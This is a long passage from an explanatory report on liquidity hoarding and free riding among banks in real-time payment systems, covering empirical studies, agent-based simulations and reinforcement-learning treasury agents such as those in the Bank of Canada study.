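Another approach compares what each bank contributes with what it uses. Diehl examined five such measures. One, described earlier, compares a bank's share of the liquidity provided with its share of the payments. A risk-based version uses the bank's average exposure over the day instead of its largest net outflow. A third measure compares when a bank has sent half its payments with when it has received half of what it is due, and a fourth does the same but gives more weight to the early hours. The last compares a bank's largest net outflow with its largest net inflow.

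Diehl calculated these scores for ten participants in the German part of TARGET2, from November 2007 to March 2012. Most were stable and close to neutral. This means either that there was little free riding, or that there was a lot and the other banks tolerated it. Diehl prefers the first explanation because the scores were low compared with those from randomly reordered payments. In the later article *Measuring free riding in large-value payment systems*, Diehl adds that unmeasured features may explain the stable differences between banks.

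The choice of measure can change the answer. In *Free-riding on Liquidity in the Colombian LVPS*, Martínez and Cepeda (2016) applied all five measures to 80 financial institutions. They randomly shuffled the payments that an institution could have sent at another time of day, recalculated the scores, and repeated this a hundred times. By chance alone, an institution's real score should fall among the lowest 5 per cent of shuffled scores about 5 per cent of the time. It did so 4.2 per cent of the time on the cost-based measure and 76.4 per cent of the time on the time-based measure.

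Brokerage firms, for example, usually start the day with no balance, so they can't pay until somebody pays them. This wait counts against them on the time-based measure, whether or not they had a choice. On the cost-based measure, only financial corporations, which mainly lend to industry, stood out as free riders, at 15.5 per cent. Banks often scored unusually high, meaning they provided more liquidity than chance would predict. The whole system used about 9 per cent less liquidity than in a simulation with random payment flows, and Martínez and Cepeda consider the harm from free riding negligible.

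None of this rules out collective delay. The cost-based measure compares shares, so the scores of all the banks in a system add up to zero. If A, B and C all hold their payments until four o'clock and then contribute equally, each gets a neutral score. The measure can detect a bank that relies on the others' money, but it can't distinguish three banks that pay promptly from three that wait for one another.

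### Payments after a shock

Periods of stress offer better evidence, because researchers can compare the same banks before and after. In August 2001, American banks held about $15 billion at the Federal Reserve and sent more than $1.6 trillion a day over Fedwire, so each dollar on account supported more than $100 of payments. They managed this partly by sending most payments between 3:30 and 5:30 p.m., when money came in about as fast as it went out. *Liquidity Effects of the Events of September 11, 2001* (McAndrews and Potter, 2002) describes this pattern as very stable.

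They describe a bank's behaviour with a simple equation:

payments sent = a + b × payments received,

where a is what the bank would send in any case and b is how much more it sends for each dollar that comes in. A high b means that money circulates quickly.

The attacks of 11 September damaged communications in Lower Manhattan and left some banks able to receive payments but not send them. The number of Fedwire payments fell by more than 40 per cent that day and their value by a quarter, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Federal Reserve's Response to the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*. Money piled up at the banks that couldn't send, and other banks, no longer sure what they would receive, wanted to hold more as a precaution. McAndrews and Potter found that b fell significantly over the following days.

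This was hoarding as defined here, and it happened even though everyone knew the cause and few doubted that the banks were solvent. The Federal Reserve lent heavily and bought securities. Once banks could count on having enough money by the evening, they resumed normal payments. The students who got stuck paying late had no lender like the Federal Reserve.

After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, banks had reason to worry about one another's solvency. In *The Role of Counterparty Risk in CHAPS*, Benos, Garratt and Zimmerman (2013) compared the share of the day's value settled by each point in the day with its average in 2006 and 2007. At the peak, CHAPS payments settled about 25 minutes later than in those years. Fedwire slowed by the same amount over the same period. In CHAPS, each pound of liquidity supported about 15 pounds of payments before the failure and about 11 afterwards.

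CHAPS banks had more than enough liquidity to pay on time, so a shortage can't explain the slowdown. Some of the delay was selective, because when the cost of insuring a bank's debt against default rose by 0.6 percentage points, other banks delayed their payments to it by about two and a half more minutes. Their caution makes sense, since a bank that pays first may not get its money back if the recipient fails later that day.

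A typical rise in the cost of borrowing between banks added about five minutes to payment delays, twice the effect of a typical rise in default risk. Together, risk and liquidity explained rather little of the variation in delays. A model containing only the previous four days' delays and permanent differences between the receiving banks accounted for 24 per cent of the variation, compared with 29 per cent for the full model.

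### When reserves are plentiful

After 2008 the Federal Reserve bought so many bonds that American banks ended up with far larger balances. If they had waited for incoming payments only because liquidity was scarce, they should then have stopped waiting. In *How abundant are reserves?*, Afonso, Duffie and colleagues (2022) tested this on the 15 largest senders on Fedwire during the first 100 business days of 2020, when total balances were well above $1 trillion.

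Banks still paid out more after money came in. In the main estimate, a 1 per cent rise in what a bank received over 15 minutes predicted a 0.4 per cent rise in what it sent in the next minute. The estimate depends on the statistical model. A simpler model predicted a rise of 0.12 per cent when it included only minutes in which a bank sent something, and an effect indistinguishable from zero when it included every minute.

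The link between incoming and outgoing payments doesn't prove that banks are holding money back, because recycling produces the same pattern. McAndrews and Potter point out that customers who can't pay until someone has paid them produce it too. The link grew stronger when reserves were lower, and banks then received more of their money late in the afternoon, which is better evidence that they were holding money back. Afonso and colleagues also cite work by Copeland, Duffie and Yang that connects late payments to the largest banks with jumps in the cost of overnight loans against Treasury bonds, as in September 2019.

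Rules introduced since the financial crisis may explain why $1 trillion can still feel scarce. Large banks, for example, must hold enough liquidity to fail in an orderly way, and they can't freely use that money for payments. These findings describe the years before the Federal Reserve began to shrink its balance sheet in 2022, so they are a poor guide to how banks time payments now.

### Calculation or routine

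Some evidence suggests that banks calculate when to pay. They delayed payments to riskier counterparties after Lehman failed, and they sent Fedwire payments later in the day when reserves were lower. Other evidence suggests that they follow routines. Banks in TARGET2 hardly reacted to late payers, Diehl's scores barely changed for years, and Swiss banks did not release payments earlier when they had plenty of money.

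Both could be true of the same bank. Its treasury may once have worked out a sensible schedule, written it into procedures and left it alone until an event like Lehman's failure forced a review. This would explain why banks respond to large changes over days or weeks but ignore many small opportunities within the day. The schedule may still make sense or may be out of date, and it is rarely possible to tell which from payment data alone.

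The distinction matters for treasury agents because software doesn't automatically take over a bank's routines. On the Fedwire estimates for 2007 given earlier, delaying a $1 million payment for four hours saved a bank between 25 and 66 cents, which is too little to be worth a cash manager's time. A learning agent can pursue that saving on every payment at almost no extra cost, and its training rewards it for doing so. If inattention partly limits how much people delay payments, automation would remove that limit.

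Software would also lack the customs that make early payment safe. Abbink and colleagues report that large Dutch banks tend to send big payments as soon as the system opens, and that smaller banks pay immediately after receiving them. The large banks will keep paying early only as long as they trust the small ones not to hold on to the money. A learning agent at a small bank would have no reason to follow this custom unless breaking it raised its costs during training.

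The simulations in the student experiment give a rough idea of how AI treasury agents might behave. Simulated players that always chose the best reply to the previous round ended up paying late under conditions in which most of the students kept paying early. A treasury agent need not be so short-sighted, and one trained on its bank's payment records might copy the habits of the staff it replaced. It could also drop a bad habit faster than people do. But its designers would have to build in or train the patience that the students showed without instruction.

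## What happened when simulated banks learned by simple rules?

Simulated banks that learn from experience tend to post less liquidity than would be best for the group, unless the cost of delaying payments is very low or very high. Many of the simulations central banks use can't show this because the banks in them don't learn.

### Replaying past payments

Before changing the rules of a payment system, a central bank can run past payments through a computer model of it. One widely used model comes from the Bank of Finland, which has distributed it to more than 80 central banks, clearing houses, universities and other institutions, according to the bank's *Payment and Settlement System Simulator* page. *Network topology, system mechanics and behavioral dynamics in interbank payment systems* (Soramäki, 2012) describes how researchers first reproduce what happened in the real system, then change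 one feature, such as how queued payments settle, and run the same payments again. The Danish and Finnish liquidity estimates given earlier came from this kind of replay.

A replay can measure how much liquidity a given set of payments needs under different rules, but the simulated banks don't react to the new rules. If a bank sent a payment at two o'clock because overdrafts were expensive, the payment still goes out at two in a replay where overdrafts are free. Soramäki calls this a form of the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that past behaviour is a poor guide to a new policy because people adapt to it.

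Assuming that banks' behaviour stays fixed could cause a large error. De Caux, Brede and McGroarty (2015), in *Payment prioritisation and liquidity risk in collateralised interbank payment systems*, cite a replay study which predicted that a liquidity-saving mechanism would let CHAPS run on up to 30 per cent less liquidity. That study assumed that banks would behave as before, though it acknowledged that a change in behaviour would have a big effect.

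The Bank of Finland's simulator can also include banks that make decisions. The *User Manual BOF-PSS3* (2024) describes one called CautiousBank, which holds back certain types of payment when its balance falls below a set level. It releases them when the balance has recovered or the day is about to end. Because a programmer wrote that rule, CautiousBank can help to show what damage hoarding does, but not whether banks would choose to hoard. The software treats each day separately by default, so a user who wants an agent to learn from one day to the next has to write extra code.

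More flexible tools exist, but many models still "treat bank behavior as static", according to See, Garcia and Li (2025) in *Simulating Blockchain Applications in Large-Value Payment Systems through Agent-Based Modeling*.

### One simulated day

Marco Galbiati of the Bank of England and Kimmo Soramäki built a model in which banks adapt. They first described it in *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems* (2007). A revised version followed in a Bank of England paper, *An agent-based model of payment systems* (2008), which became a journal article with the same title in 2011.

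The main version has 15 identical banks, a number chosen to resemble CHAPS. Each bank decides at the start of the day how much liquidity to post and can't add more later. Customers' payment orders arrive at random, each for one unit of money and equally likely to involve any pair of banks. In the 2008 version, a bank receives about 200 orders a day. It pays them immediately, oldest first, as long as it has money. When its money runs out, new orders wait in a queue until another bank pays it.

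At the close, each bank adds up its costs:

cost = λ × liquidity posted + κ × total delay.

Here λ is the price of a unit of liquidity for the day and κ is the price of delay. In the 2007 version, λ is 1 and κ is the cost of delaying one payment for a whole day. If κ is 8, delaying a payment for half a day costs 4, as much as posting four units of liquidity. A bank that posts 20 units and delays three payments for half a day each has a total cost of 20 + 12 = 32.

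The banks choose only how much liquidity to post, since the program releases payments whenever there is money. Galbiati and Soramäki argue that a bank would choose to release payments immediately anyway, because it pays for its liquidity at the start of the day, but that this would no longer hold if some payments were more urgent than others. Banks in the model can therefore free ride by posting little, but they cannot cause gridlock by refusing to pay when they have money.

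No simple formula gives the delay for a given amount of liquidity. When money is scarce, a single payment can release a queued payment at the next bank, which releases another, and so on. Galbiati and Soramäki therefore simulated the day many times to estimate average costs. They found that a bank's cost depended almost entirely on how much it posted itself and how much the others posted in total. How that total was split among the others made a difference of only about 2 per cent, so each bank was in effect playing against the rest of the system as a single opponent.

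### Learning from the record

The banks learn by fictitious play, a rule from the 1950s in which a player counts how often the others have made each choice, treats those frequencies as probabilities, and picks the best response. In the two-bank fee game described earlier, a bank using this rule would count the mornings the other bank had delayed, and pay early if they made up less than 40 per cent of the total.

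In the payment model, the estimated probability that the others will post an amount x is

(1 + days on which they posted x) / (days so far + number of possible amounts).

The 1 in the numerator gives every amount the same probability before the first day. Suppose there are 40 possible amounts and the others have posted x on 29 of the past 60 days. The bank puts the probability of x at 30/100, or 30 per cent. It calculates the probability of every other amount the same way and posts the amount with the lowest expected cost.

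In the student experiment, the simulated players that drifted into late payment responded only to the previous round. Fictitious play instead gives every past day equal weight, so one bad day matters less as the record grows.

In the 2008 version, the banks know what each combination of choices would cost them, but in the 2007 version they also have to learn this, by trying amounts at random and averaging the costs. A run ended when no bank had changed its choice for ten days in a row. Galbiati and Soramäki carried out 30 runs at each price of delay, and all of them ended this way.

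When fictitious play settles on fixed choices, those choices form a Nash equilibrium, because a bank that could save money by posting a different amount would eventually learn to do so from its record of the others' behaviour. This is only approximately true in the 2007 version, where a bank may not have tried the better amount often enough to notice. A more powerful learner, such as a neural network, would also have no reason to post more at that point if it cared only about its own bank's costs that day.

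### How much the banks posted

The amount of liquidity the banks posted depended heavily on the cost of delaying payments. In the 2007 version, with about 10,000 payments a day, the 15 banks together posted about 50 units, or 0.5 per cent of the value of the day's payments, when delaying a payment for a day cost an eighth as much as a unit of liquidity. They posted about 1,044 units, or 10.4 per cent, when delay cost 512 times as much as liquidity. As delay became more expensive, the amount posted rose slowly, then quickly, and levelled off once the banks had enough money to avoid nearly all delays.

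The learned choices cost the banks less than posting enough to pay everything promptly. They also cost less than delaying everything until the close, except at the lowest price of delay, where the two cost the same. The banks had learned something useful, but the outcome could still be inefficient because these comparisons cover only two extreme policies.

In the 2008 version, Galbiati and Soramäki tested efficiency by comparing the equilibrium with the amount that would minimise the banks' combined costs if all posted the same. The two roughly coincided when the cost of delay was very low or very high. Between those extremes, the banks posted too little. The paper charts the shortfall but doesn't give a figure for it or for its cost to the banks.

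The shortfall arises because other banks reuse the money that one bank posts. Suppose that posting one more unit would cost bank A 1, save it 0.8 in delay costs, and save each of the other 14 banks 0.1. The banks together would gain a net 1.2, but A would lose 0.2, so A doesn't post the unit. This matters less when delay costs almost nothing, because there is little to save, or when delay is very expensive, because each bank already posts enough for its own sake.

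Galbiati and Soramäki also argue that every equilibrium of the model has the same total liquidity, even if different banks provide it. More trust between banks wouldn't help, because a bank that expects the others to post plenty has less reason to post anything itself. In a stag hunt, by contrast, banks that trusted one another could move to a better equilibrium and stay there.

At the lowest delay price in the 2008 paper, the banks ended up posting one unit about 91 per cent of the time and nothing about 9 per cent of the time. No payment can settle if every bank posts nothing, but when they all post one unit and payments flow, each bank would rather post nothing and use the others' money.

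A system with more banks needs more liquidity even if no bank free rides. A bank's balance rises and falls at random as payments come in and go out, and the typical size of these swings grows with the square root of the number of payments. If four times as many banks share the same payments, each bank's balance swings half as much, so each needs half the reserve and the system needs twice the liquidity in total. At high delay costs, Galbiati and Soramäki found that 50 banks needed 215 per cent of what 15 banks did, somewhat more than the 183 per cent that the square-root rule predicts. A difference in liquidity between small and large simulations of treasury agents can therefore come partly from the number of banks rather than from the agents' behaviour.

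### Learning from rewards alone

A bank using fictitious play keeps track of what the others do. *Designing large value payment systems* (Markose, Alentorn and colleagues, 2011), which had a co-author at the Bank of England, tried a simpler rule that uses only a bank's own results. The economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth had developed the rule to predict how people play games. In its basic form, each possible choice has a score, and the player picks a choice with a probability equal to its share of the total score. When a choice earns a reward, the reward is added to its score. If ten choices start with a score of 10 each and one of them earns a reward of 10, its probability rises from 10 to about 18 per cent.

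Markose and colleagues used one day of real CHAPS payments. Because the data recorded only when banks submitted payments to the system, the researchers assigned each payment a random earlier time at which the customer had asked for it. To settle every payment immediately, the banks would have needed £17.6 billion of liquidity. The net amounts they owed at the end of the day came to £5.6 billion. Each bank chose a number α between 0 and 1 that placed it between these two limits:

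liquidity = upper limit − α × (upper limit − lower limit).

At first the banks chose among ten values of α with equal probability, so they would have posted roughly £11 billion on average. After 50 simulated days, the average α had fallen to about 0.35. That corresponds to about £13.4 billion under the formula, though Markose and colleagues describe it as £12–13 billion. Either way, the banks had learned to post more than at the start.

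Delays were then only about 0.1 per cent of the maximum, weighted by each payment's value and how long it waited. Delays would reach the maximum if customers requested every payment at the opening and none settled until the close. Markose and colleagues conclude that banks could learn to operate without much free riding.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Markose and colleagues compared the result with the upper and lower limits, not with the amount that would have minimised the banks' combined costs. Their figures for delays at six levels of liquidity allow a rough check. Of those levels, £12.8 billion is the cheapest for the banks as a group if delaying a pound for a whole day costs between about 9 and 15 times as much as posting it. The banks should have posted more if delay costs more than that, and less if it costs less. So the banks may have been free riding to some extent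 even though almost every payment went through on time. Markose and colleagues call the learning results preliminary and say they depend heavily on the costs of delay and liquidity.

Judging by the same figures, a liquidity shortfall seems to do serious harm only when it is large. Cutting liquidity from £17.6 billion to £12.8 billion delayed the equivalent of £229 million for a full day. Cutting it further, to £5.6 billion, raised this to £3.8 billion.

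At that lowest level, even the order in which banks sent their queued payments mattered. Everything eventually settled when they sent the oldest first, but when they sent the smallest first, two banks ended the day owing each other ten payments worth £7.8 billion, and neither had enough money to make even its smallest payment. This was gridlock in the strict sense, since offsetting would have settled the payments.

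### Posting at the opening or borrowing just in time

The banks described so far pay for their liquidity at the opening. Markose and colleagues also simulated banks that post nothing in advance and borrow from the central bank when they need to, paying interest by the minute. These banks followed a fixed rule and did not learn.

A bank with an order it can't fund waits for incoming money, but only up to a deadline. The earlier it borrows, the more interest it pays. The longer it waits, the more the delay costs, and this cost rises steeply towards the close. For a bank with an empty account, the cheapest time to borrow is s minutes before the close, where

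s = √(b × m / i).

Here m is the number of minutes left when the order arrives, i is the interest rate, and b measures how much delay matters. If an order arrives with 400 minutes left and b is 100 times i, the bank borrows 200 minutes before the close. If the interest rate is four times as high, it waits until 100 minutes before the close.

When banks used £12.8 billion of liquidity, those that posted at the opening delayed £12.3 billion of payments, while those that borrowed just in time delayed £44.8 billion. Weighted by time, the difference was proportionally much larger, at £0.2 billion against £10.2 billion.

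Part of this gap arises because just-in-time banks have their borrowed money for only part of the day, and because Markose and colleagues reduced those banks' borrowing to £12.8 billion by lowering their cost of delay. But the shorter borrowing time can't explain most of the gap. Just-in-time banks that used £12.5 billion had the equivalent of £9.5 billion for the full day, yet their time-weighted delays were nearly eight times those of banks that had posted only £8 billion at the opening.

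These simulations indicate roughly how much delay can arise when banks pay for liquidity based on how long they use it, even if no bank is trying to exploit the others. The just-in-time banks set their deadlines without considering the money they could expect to receive. A treasury agent that considered this money would probably wait longer.

### When banks can hold payments back

Banks that pay at the opening may still hold money back for urgent orders, as in Merrouche and Schanz's model. De Caux and colleagues added this possibility to Galbiati and Soramäki's model. In their version, 15 banks each choose how much liquidity to post and how much to reserve for urgent payments. A bank makes urgent payments whenever it has any money, but ordinary ones only if its balance is above the reserve. With a reserve of 5 and a balance of 7, for example, it can send two ordinary payments and then has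 to hold any other ordinary payments until more money comes in.

Some reserve benefits the whole system, because delaying an ordinary payment costs less than delaying an urgent one. But when each bank chose its reserve and its liquidity to minimise its own costs, the banks hoarded liquidity and the system's total cost rose. A bank benefits from its own reserve, while other banks bear part of the cost because they have to wait for the money.

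Banks posted too little even when the program released every payment as soon as there was money, so under-posting doesn't depend on whether banks can hold payments back. Letting them choose when to pay adds a second problem, because a treasury agent that controls both decisions could post too little and then also hold back payments.

Whether real banks would face these problems depends on what liquidity costs them. De Caux and colleagues report that CHAPS banks used to post more collateral than they needed, because regulators already required them to hold it and let them use it for payments during the day. Posting it cost much less than its market price would suggest, so banks had little incentive to free ride. Later rules required them to hold a separate reserve for intraday payments, which made liquidity more expensive and increased that incentive.

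## What did reinforcement-learning agents learn in the Bank of Canada's study?

Two simulated banks, each controlled by a small neural network, learned to reduce the cost of their own payments, and in simple cases they came close to the cheapest strategy. They didn't hoard liquidity, but most experiments gave them no incentive to. When the researchers made delay cheap, one bank learned to post less liquidity and wait for the other's payments.

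Castro, Desai and colleagues ran these experiments at the Bank of Canada with partners at Google and the University of California, Santa Barbara. They reported the results in *Estimating Policy Functions in Payments Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a working paper that later became a journal article. One aim was to help regulators judge how liquidity and risk would change if banks began to use such software.

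Each bank in the Canadian study learns only from the costs of its own past choices, unlike the banks in Galbiati and Soramäki's model. Markose and colleagues' banks also learned this way, but they couldn't adapt their choice to the day ahead. The neural networks in the Canadian study can learn to post more collateral on a day with heavy morning payments than on a quiet one.

### The simulated day

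Banks A and B make payments only to each other. At the start of the day, each decides what share of its collateral to turn into liquidity, in steps of 5 per cent from nothing to all of it. In each later period, customers send new payment orders, and the bank pays some share of what is due, up to the money it has. Its balance then changes as follows:

new balance = old balance − payments sent + payments received.

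Money that a bank receives in one period can fund its payments only from the next period on. At the end of the day, the central bank lends each bank whatever it still needs, so every payment settles that day.

In the main experiments, a bank's cost for the day is

0.1 × liquidity posted + 0.2 × payments held over, summed over all periods + 0.4 × borrowing at the close.

Castro and colleagues had some evidence for making end-of-day loans more expensive than morning liquidity. The Bank of Canada charged 25 basis points above the market rate for these loans, and banks rarely took them. The cost of delay depends on contracts between banks and their clients, which the researchers couldn't see, so they set it between the other two costs and varied it later.

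The bank pays the liquidity price once for the whole day, however long it uses the money, but it pays the delay price again for every period it holds back a payment. With twelve hourly periods, delaying a dollar of payments for one hour costs twice as much as posting a dollar of liquidity for the day. If the liquidity price is spread over the twelve hours, an hour of delay costs 24 times as much as an hour of liquidity. By contrast, the Fedwire study by Atalay and colleagues, described earlier, estimated that delaying even a time-critical payment costs less than borrowing for the same length of time.

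### How the agents learn

The agents learn with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. For the opening decision, the network takes in the bank's own payment orders for the whole day, which is more than a real cash manager knows, and produces a probability for each of the 21 possible amounts of liquidity. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The agent draws an amount at random according to those probabilities, and the program plays out the day.
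2. The program adds up what the day cost the bank.
3. After ten such days, the algorithm adjusts the network so that amounts followed by low costs become more likely and amounts followed by high costs become less likely.

The adjustment is

θ ← θ + α × G × ∇log π(a | s),

where θ stands for the network's weights, s for what the agent observed, a for the amount it chose and π for the probability it gave that amount. The term ∇log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make the same choice more likely next time. G is the day's reward, which is its cost with a minus sign, and α sets the size of the step.

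Because G is negative, the algorithm makes each amount the agent tries less likely, in proportion to its cost. If posting half the collateral costs 6 and posting a fifth costs 3, the algorithm lowers the probability of the first choice twice as strongly as the second. The probabilities must still add up to 100 per cent, so over many days probability shifts towards the amounts that cost less than average.

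Both agents learn at the same time, each with its own network and its own costs. Neither observes the other's balance, orders or choices, or has any information that another bank exists. Agent A observes agent B's payments only as money that arrives at certain hours. If B learns to post more liquidity, that money arrives sooner and A can get by with less. A's new choice then changes conditions for B. The agents also have no information about previous days, so neither can punish the other for paying late the day before.

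### A case with a known answer

Castro and colleagues first tested the method on a two-period day, for which they could calculate the equilibrium. A has nothing to pay in the first period and 0.15 of collateral to pay in the second. B has 0.15 of collateral to pay in the first period and 0.05 in the second.

B receives nothing in the first period, so it has to fund both payments itself. Its best choice is to post 0.20, at a cost of 0.02. A receives B's 0.15 in the first period and can send it back in the second, so its best choice is to post nothing, at no cost. These two choices form the only Nash equilibrium.

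The researchers trained the pair 50 times, and each time the agents started with no knowledge of the game. On average, both agents moved quickly towards these amounts and costs. The result shows that the algorithm can find an equilibrium, at least in a very small game.

In this equilibrium, B bears the entire cost. Gofman (2021) gave a similar example in a conference discussion of *Estimating Policy Functions in Payments Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. In Gofman's example, bank A has to pay bank B $10 billion at 8:01, B has to pay it back at 8:02, and both know this. A should pledge $10 billion of collateral and B nothing, which Gofman calls free riding. But B does no harm, because it pays on time and any collateral it pledged would sit unused. In the terms used here, B is recycling A's liquidity.

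### Twelve hours of Canadian payments

The larger test used payments between two participants in the Large Value Transfer System (LVTS), Canada's main system for large payments at the time. For each of 380 business days between January 2018 and August 2019, Castro and colleagues added up each bank's hourly payments to the other and divided them by the collateral the bank had pledged that day. They trained the agents on 90 per cent of the days and kept the rest for testing.

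Both agents began by posting about half their collateral, because their networks started with random weights. Both then posted less, but A cut its amount more than B, which had more to pay. Their costs stopped falling after about 60 of the 100 training rounds, or roughly 600 simulated days.

Neither agent settled on a single amount. Castro and colleagues think this is because each was learning while the other was still changing, which made incoming payments hard to predict. With the largest training step size, the agents quickly fixed on an amount that was too expensive and stopped exploring. When they adjusted after every simulated day, some runs never found a good policy. If a treasury agent posts too much or too little, the cause may therefore be its training settings rather than its incentives.

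To see how much better the two banks could have done together, the researchers calculated what every pair of liquidity choices would have cost on each of the 380 days. They picked the cheapest pair for each day, as a planner in charge of both banks would. They charted the average cost of these pairs against the agents' combined cost but gave no figure for the difference.

If the agents' costs are higher than the planner's, free riding should explain almost none of the difference at these prices. If a bank is one dollar short for a single hour, the delay costs it 20 cents, while posting the dollar would have cost 10. A bank that knew what payments were coming would therefore post enough to make all of its own promptly, out of self-interest alone, and the other bank would receive its money as early as possible. The planner would choose the same amount, apart from rounding to steps of 5 per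 cent. Any remaining difference comes mainly from imperfect learning and from the planner knowing both banks' orders, while each agent sees only its own.

### Why the agents had no reason to hoard

In the liquidity tests, as in Galbiati and Soramäki's model, the program released payments whenever there was money, so the agents could post too little liquidity but couldn't hoard it.

Castro and colleagues examined timing in a separate test. Each agent again faced twelve hours of Canadian payments and chose what share of the amount due to send each hour. This time it didn't know an hour's orders until that hour came. Both agents received enough liquidity to cover the whole day's payments at no charge, and their only cost was 20 cents per dollar for each hour of delay.

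At first the agents sent about half of what was due, but they soon learned to send nearly everything immediately. This is the free-credit case from the two-bank game, so a competent learner would almost certainly reach that result. The test does show that a learning agent that delays payments at random will stop if it gains nothing by delaying. An agent whose caution comes from written text may not do the same.

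The prisoner's dilemma described earlier requires liquidity to cost more than delay. In the main liquidity test, delay cost twice as much as liquidity, and in the timing test, liquidity was free, so neither test could produce the dilemma, however well the agents learned.

### When delay was cheap

The researchers also varied the price of delay from 0.01 to 0.3, keeping the price of liquidity at 0.1 and the price of borrowing at 0.4. When the price of delay was above 0.1, the agents posted more liquidity as it rose, and their total costs increased only a little. Below 0.1, agent A's costs were very sensitive to the price of delay. A learned to post less liquidity and wait for B's payments, which lowered its total cost.

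A was therefore relying on money that B had posted, which meant making some of its own payments late. This is free riding, and the agent did it without being instructed to. It's the clearest sign in the study of how treasury agents might behave if delay costs little.

It isn't yet the collective failure, in which all the banks lose. Castro and colleagues' cost formula helps show why. Suppose each bank owes the other $1 in the first of two periods and nothing in the second. The table gives one bank's cost in cents at three sets of prices from the study.

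| Price of liquidity, delay and borrowing | It posts $1 | Only the other posts $1 | Neither posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20 and 40 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 10, 5 and 40 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| 40, 20 and 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

At the main prices, in the first row, posting is always cheaper than waiting. In the second row, waiting is cheaper if the other bank posts, since it costs 5 cents instead of 10. If the other bank doesn't post, posting is cheaper because a bank that waits would need an expensive loan at the close. One bank therefore posts and the other uses the first bank's money, as in the Swiss system before the central bank began to lend. Together they spend 15 cents, compared with 20 if both post.

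In the experiment behind the third row, Castro and colleagues swapped the prices of liquidity and borrowing. The agents then posted less, but they still posted some because delay was costly. In the two-period example, waiting is the better choice whatever the other bank does. But each bank also pays less when both wait (30 cents instead of 40), so this isn't a dilemma either.

No set of prices would turn this small example into a prisoner's dilemma. Each dollar a bank posts costs it the same whether or not the other bank pays promptly, because the charge covers the whole day. In Bech and Garratt's collateral game, a bank's cost rises if the other bank delays.

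Over a longer day, one bank's late payments can hold up the other's later ones. The banks could then post too little liquidity as a group, as they did in Galbiati and Soramäki's model, which also charged for liquidity once a day. Castro and colleagues compared the banks with the planner only at the main prices, so their tests with cheap delay don't show whether the banks posted too little.

The researchers attribute A's behaviour to its lower payment demands, but two other pairs of banks suggest that timing may matter more. In one pair, bank C had the larger demand, almost all of it in the last three hours, and its costs changed most with the price of delay. In the other pair, E and F had similar payments throughout the day, and the price of delay made little difference. A bank whose partner pays early has more incoming money to wait for. A's partner, B, had its busiest hours in the earlier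 part of the day, which fits this explanation.

### Holding money back for a large payment

In the working paper, banks can split a payment into parts of any size. Real banks usually have to send a payment whole, which gives them a reason to save money for a large one.

Suppose a bank has 10 units and owes 6 in small payments now. It will receive 2 before the next period, when a single payment of 8 falls due. If it sends all 6 now, it will have only 6 in the next period, so the whole payment of 8 will have to wait. If it sends only 4, it will have 8 and can make the large payment on time. It then delays 2 units for two periods instead of 8 units for one, which halves the cost of delay.

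At a conference in October 2021, Castro and colleagues presented an experiment in which an agent, for the first time, simultaneously learned how much liquidity to post and when to pay over a day of three periods. When it could split every payment, it had no reason to hold anything back. When part of the second period's payments was indivisible, the agent posted more at the start of the day, held back some money in the first period, then made all its payments in the second.

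A poster by Castro, Desai and colleagues, *Discrete Payments Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same behaviour in an agent that used deep Q-learning. Deep Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in a given situation and picks the best one, whereas REINFORCE adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

These agents had learned to hoard liquidity as a precaution, like the banks in Merrouche and Schanz's model, and hoarding was the right decision for each agent's own bank.

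But only one bank was learning. The other had plenty of liquidity and was programmed to pay without delay, so the learning agent's caution never caused its partner to pay late. To test whether such caution becomes a collective problem, both banks would have to learn at once, with indivisible or urgent payments on both sides.

### From two agents to a payment system

A real payment system has far more than two agents. Castro and colleagues argue that this needn't matter much if a bank treats all its partners alike, since it then faces a single stream of incoming money. Galbiati and Soramäki's results partly support this, because a bank's costs in their model depended almost entirely on the total liquidity the others posted. But a larger system changes the incentive to post liquidity. When there are only two banks, every dollar that A sends goes to B and can come back as soon as B pays, whereas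 in a system of fifteen, much of the benefit goes to banks that may have nothing to send A that day.

Gofman raises a more basic doubt about the data, which show when Canadian banks sent their payments but not when customers requested them. If a bank received an order at nine and held it until two, the simulation treats it as a new order at two. The demands that the agents face therefore already include any delays by the real banks, and an agent that pays every order immediately in the simulation may be reproducing a cautious human schedule.

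Gofman also points out that the study models only one of the two ways to pay in the LVTS. It leaves out the one banks mainly used, in which payments settled on a net basis and credit limits between banks replaced most collateral. The danger there was that banks would cut one another's limits and leave critical payments stuck.

There is also evidence that Canadian banks sometimes did the opposite of hoarding. Gofman cites earlier work with Chapman and Jafri that found large banks put extra liquidity into the LVTS when the system was under stress. A bank has reasons to do this that the simulated costs leave out. It wants its clients to receive their money, and it doesn't want a borrower to miss a repayment for lack of collateral. An agent that learns only from the costs of liquidity, delay and borrowing would not account for these reasons unless its designers added them.

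### Later work with learning agents

In June 2021, Castro and colleagues listed four next steps: training the decisions of how much to post and when to pay together, making payments indivisible, adding a market in which banks lend to each other during the day, and including more agents. The single-bank experiments partly covered the first two. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have put several deep-learning banks into one payment system and let each of them make both decisions.

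The closest multi-agent work is *A computational model of bilateral credit limits in payment systems* (Bewaji, 2024), which models how LVTS participants set the credit limits that Gofman had in mind. The model is a game among agents that learn from payment and credit data. Free riding comes up as a concern for regulators, but the agents decide how much credit to extend, not when to pay.

Other researchers have improved the learning methods for a single treasury. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions in which forecasts improve during the day while some options expire. One test simulates a firm that moves cash between five or ten of its own accounts. Transfer routes close as the day goes on, and the firm pays a penalty if an account runs short. The researchers, most of whom work at the payments company Ant International, also report on a production-scale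 version that has gone into use.

Their agent follows a simple principle. At each stage, it deals first with the options that are about to expire and leaves everything else until better information arrives, as long as

cost of waiting ≤ value of the information gained by waiting.

In the five-account test, building this principle into a standard learning algorithm raised its average score by about 118 points. A conventional optimiser using the same forecasts still did best.

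The principle is sensible for one firm's own accounts, because holding money back in one account doesn't cause money to be held back in another. But a bank in an RTGS system can nearly always send an ordinary payment later in the day, so an agent built this way would wait to see what payments come in whenever delay carries little penalty. If two banks used such agents, each would be waiting partly to see whether the other had paid.

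## How does a language model behave as one bank's cash manager?

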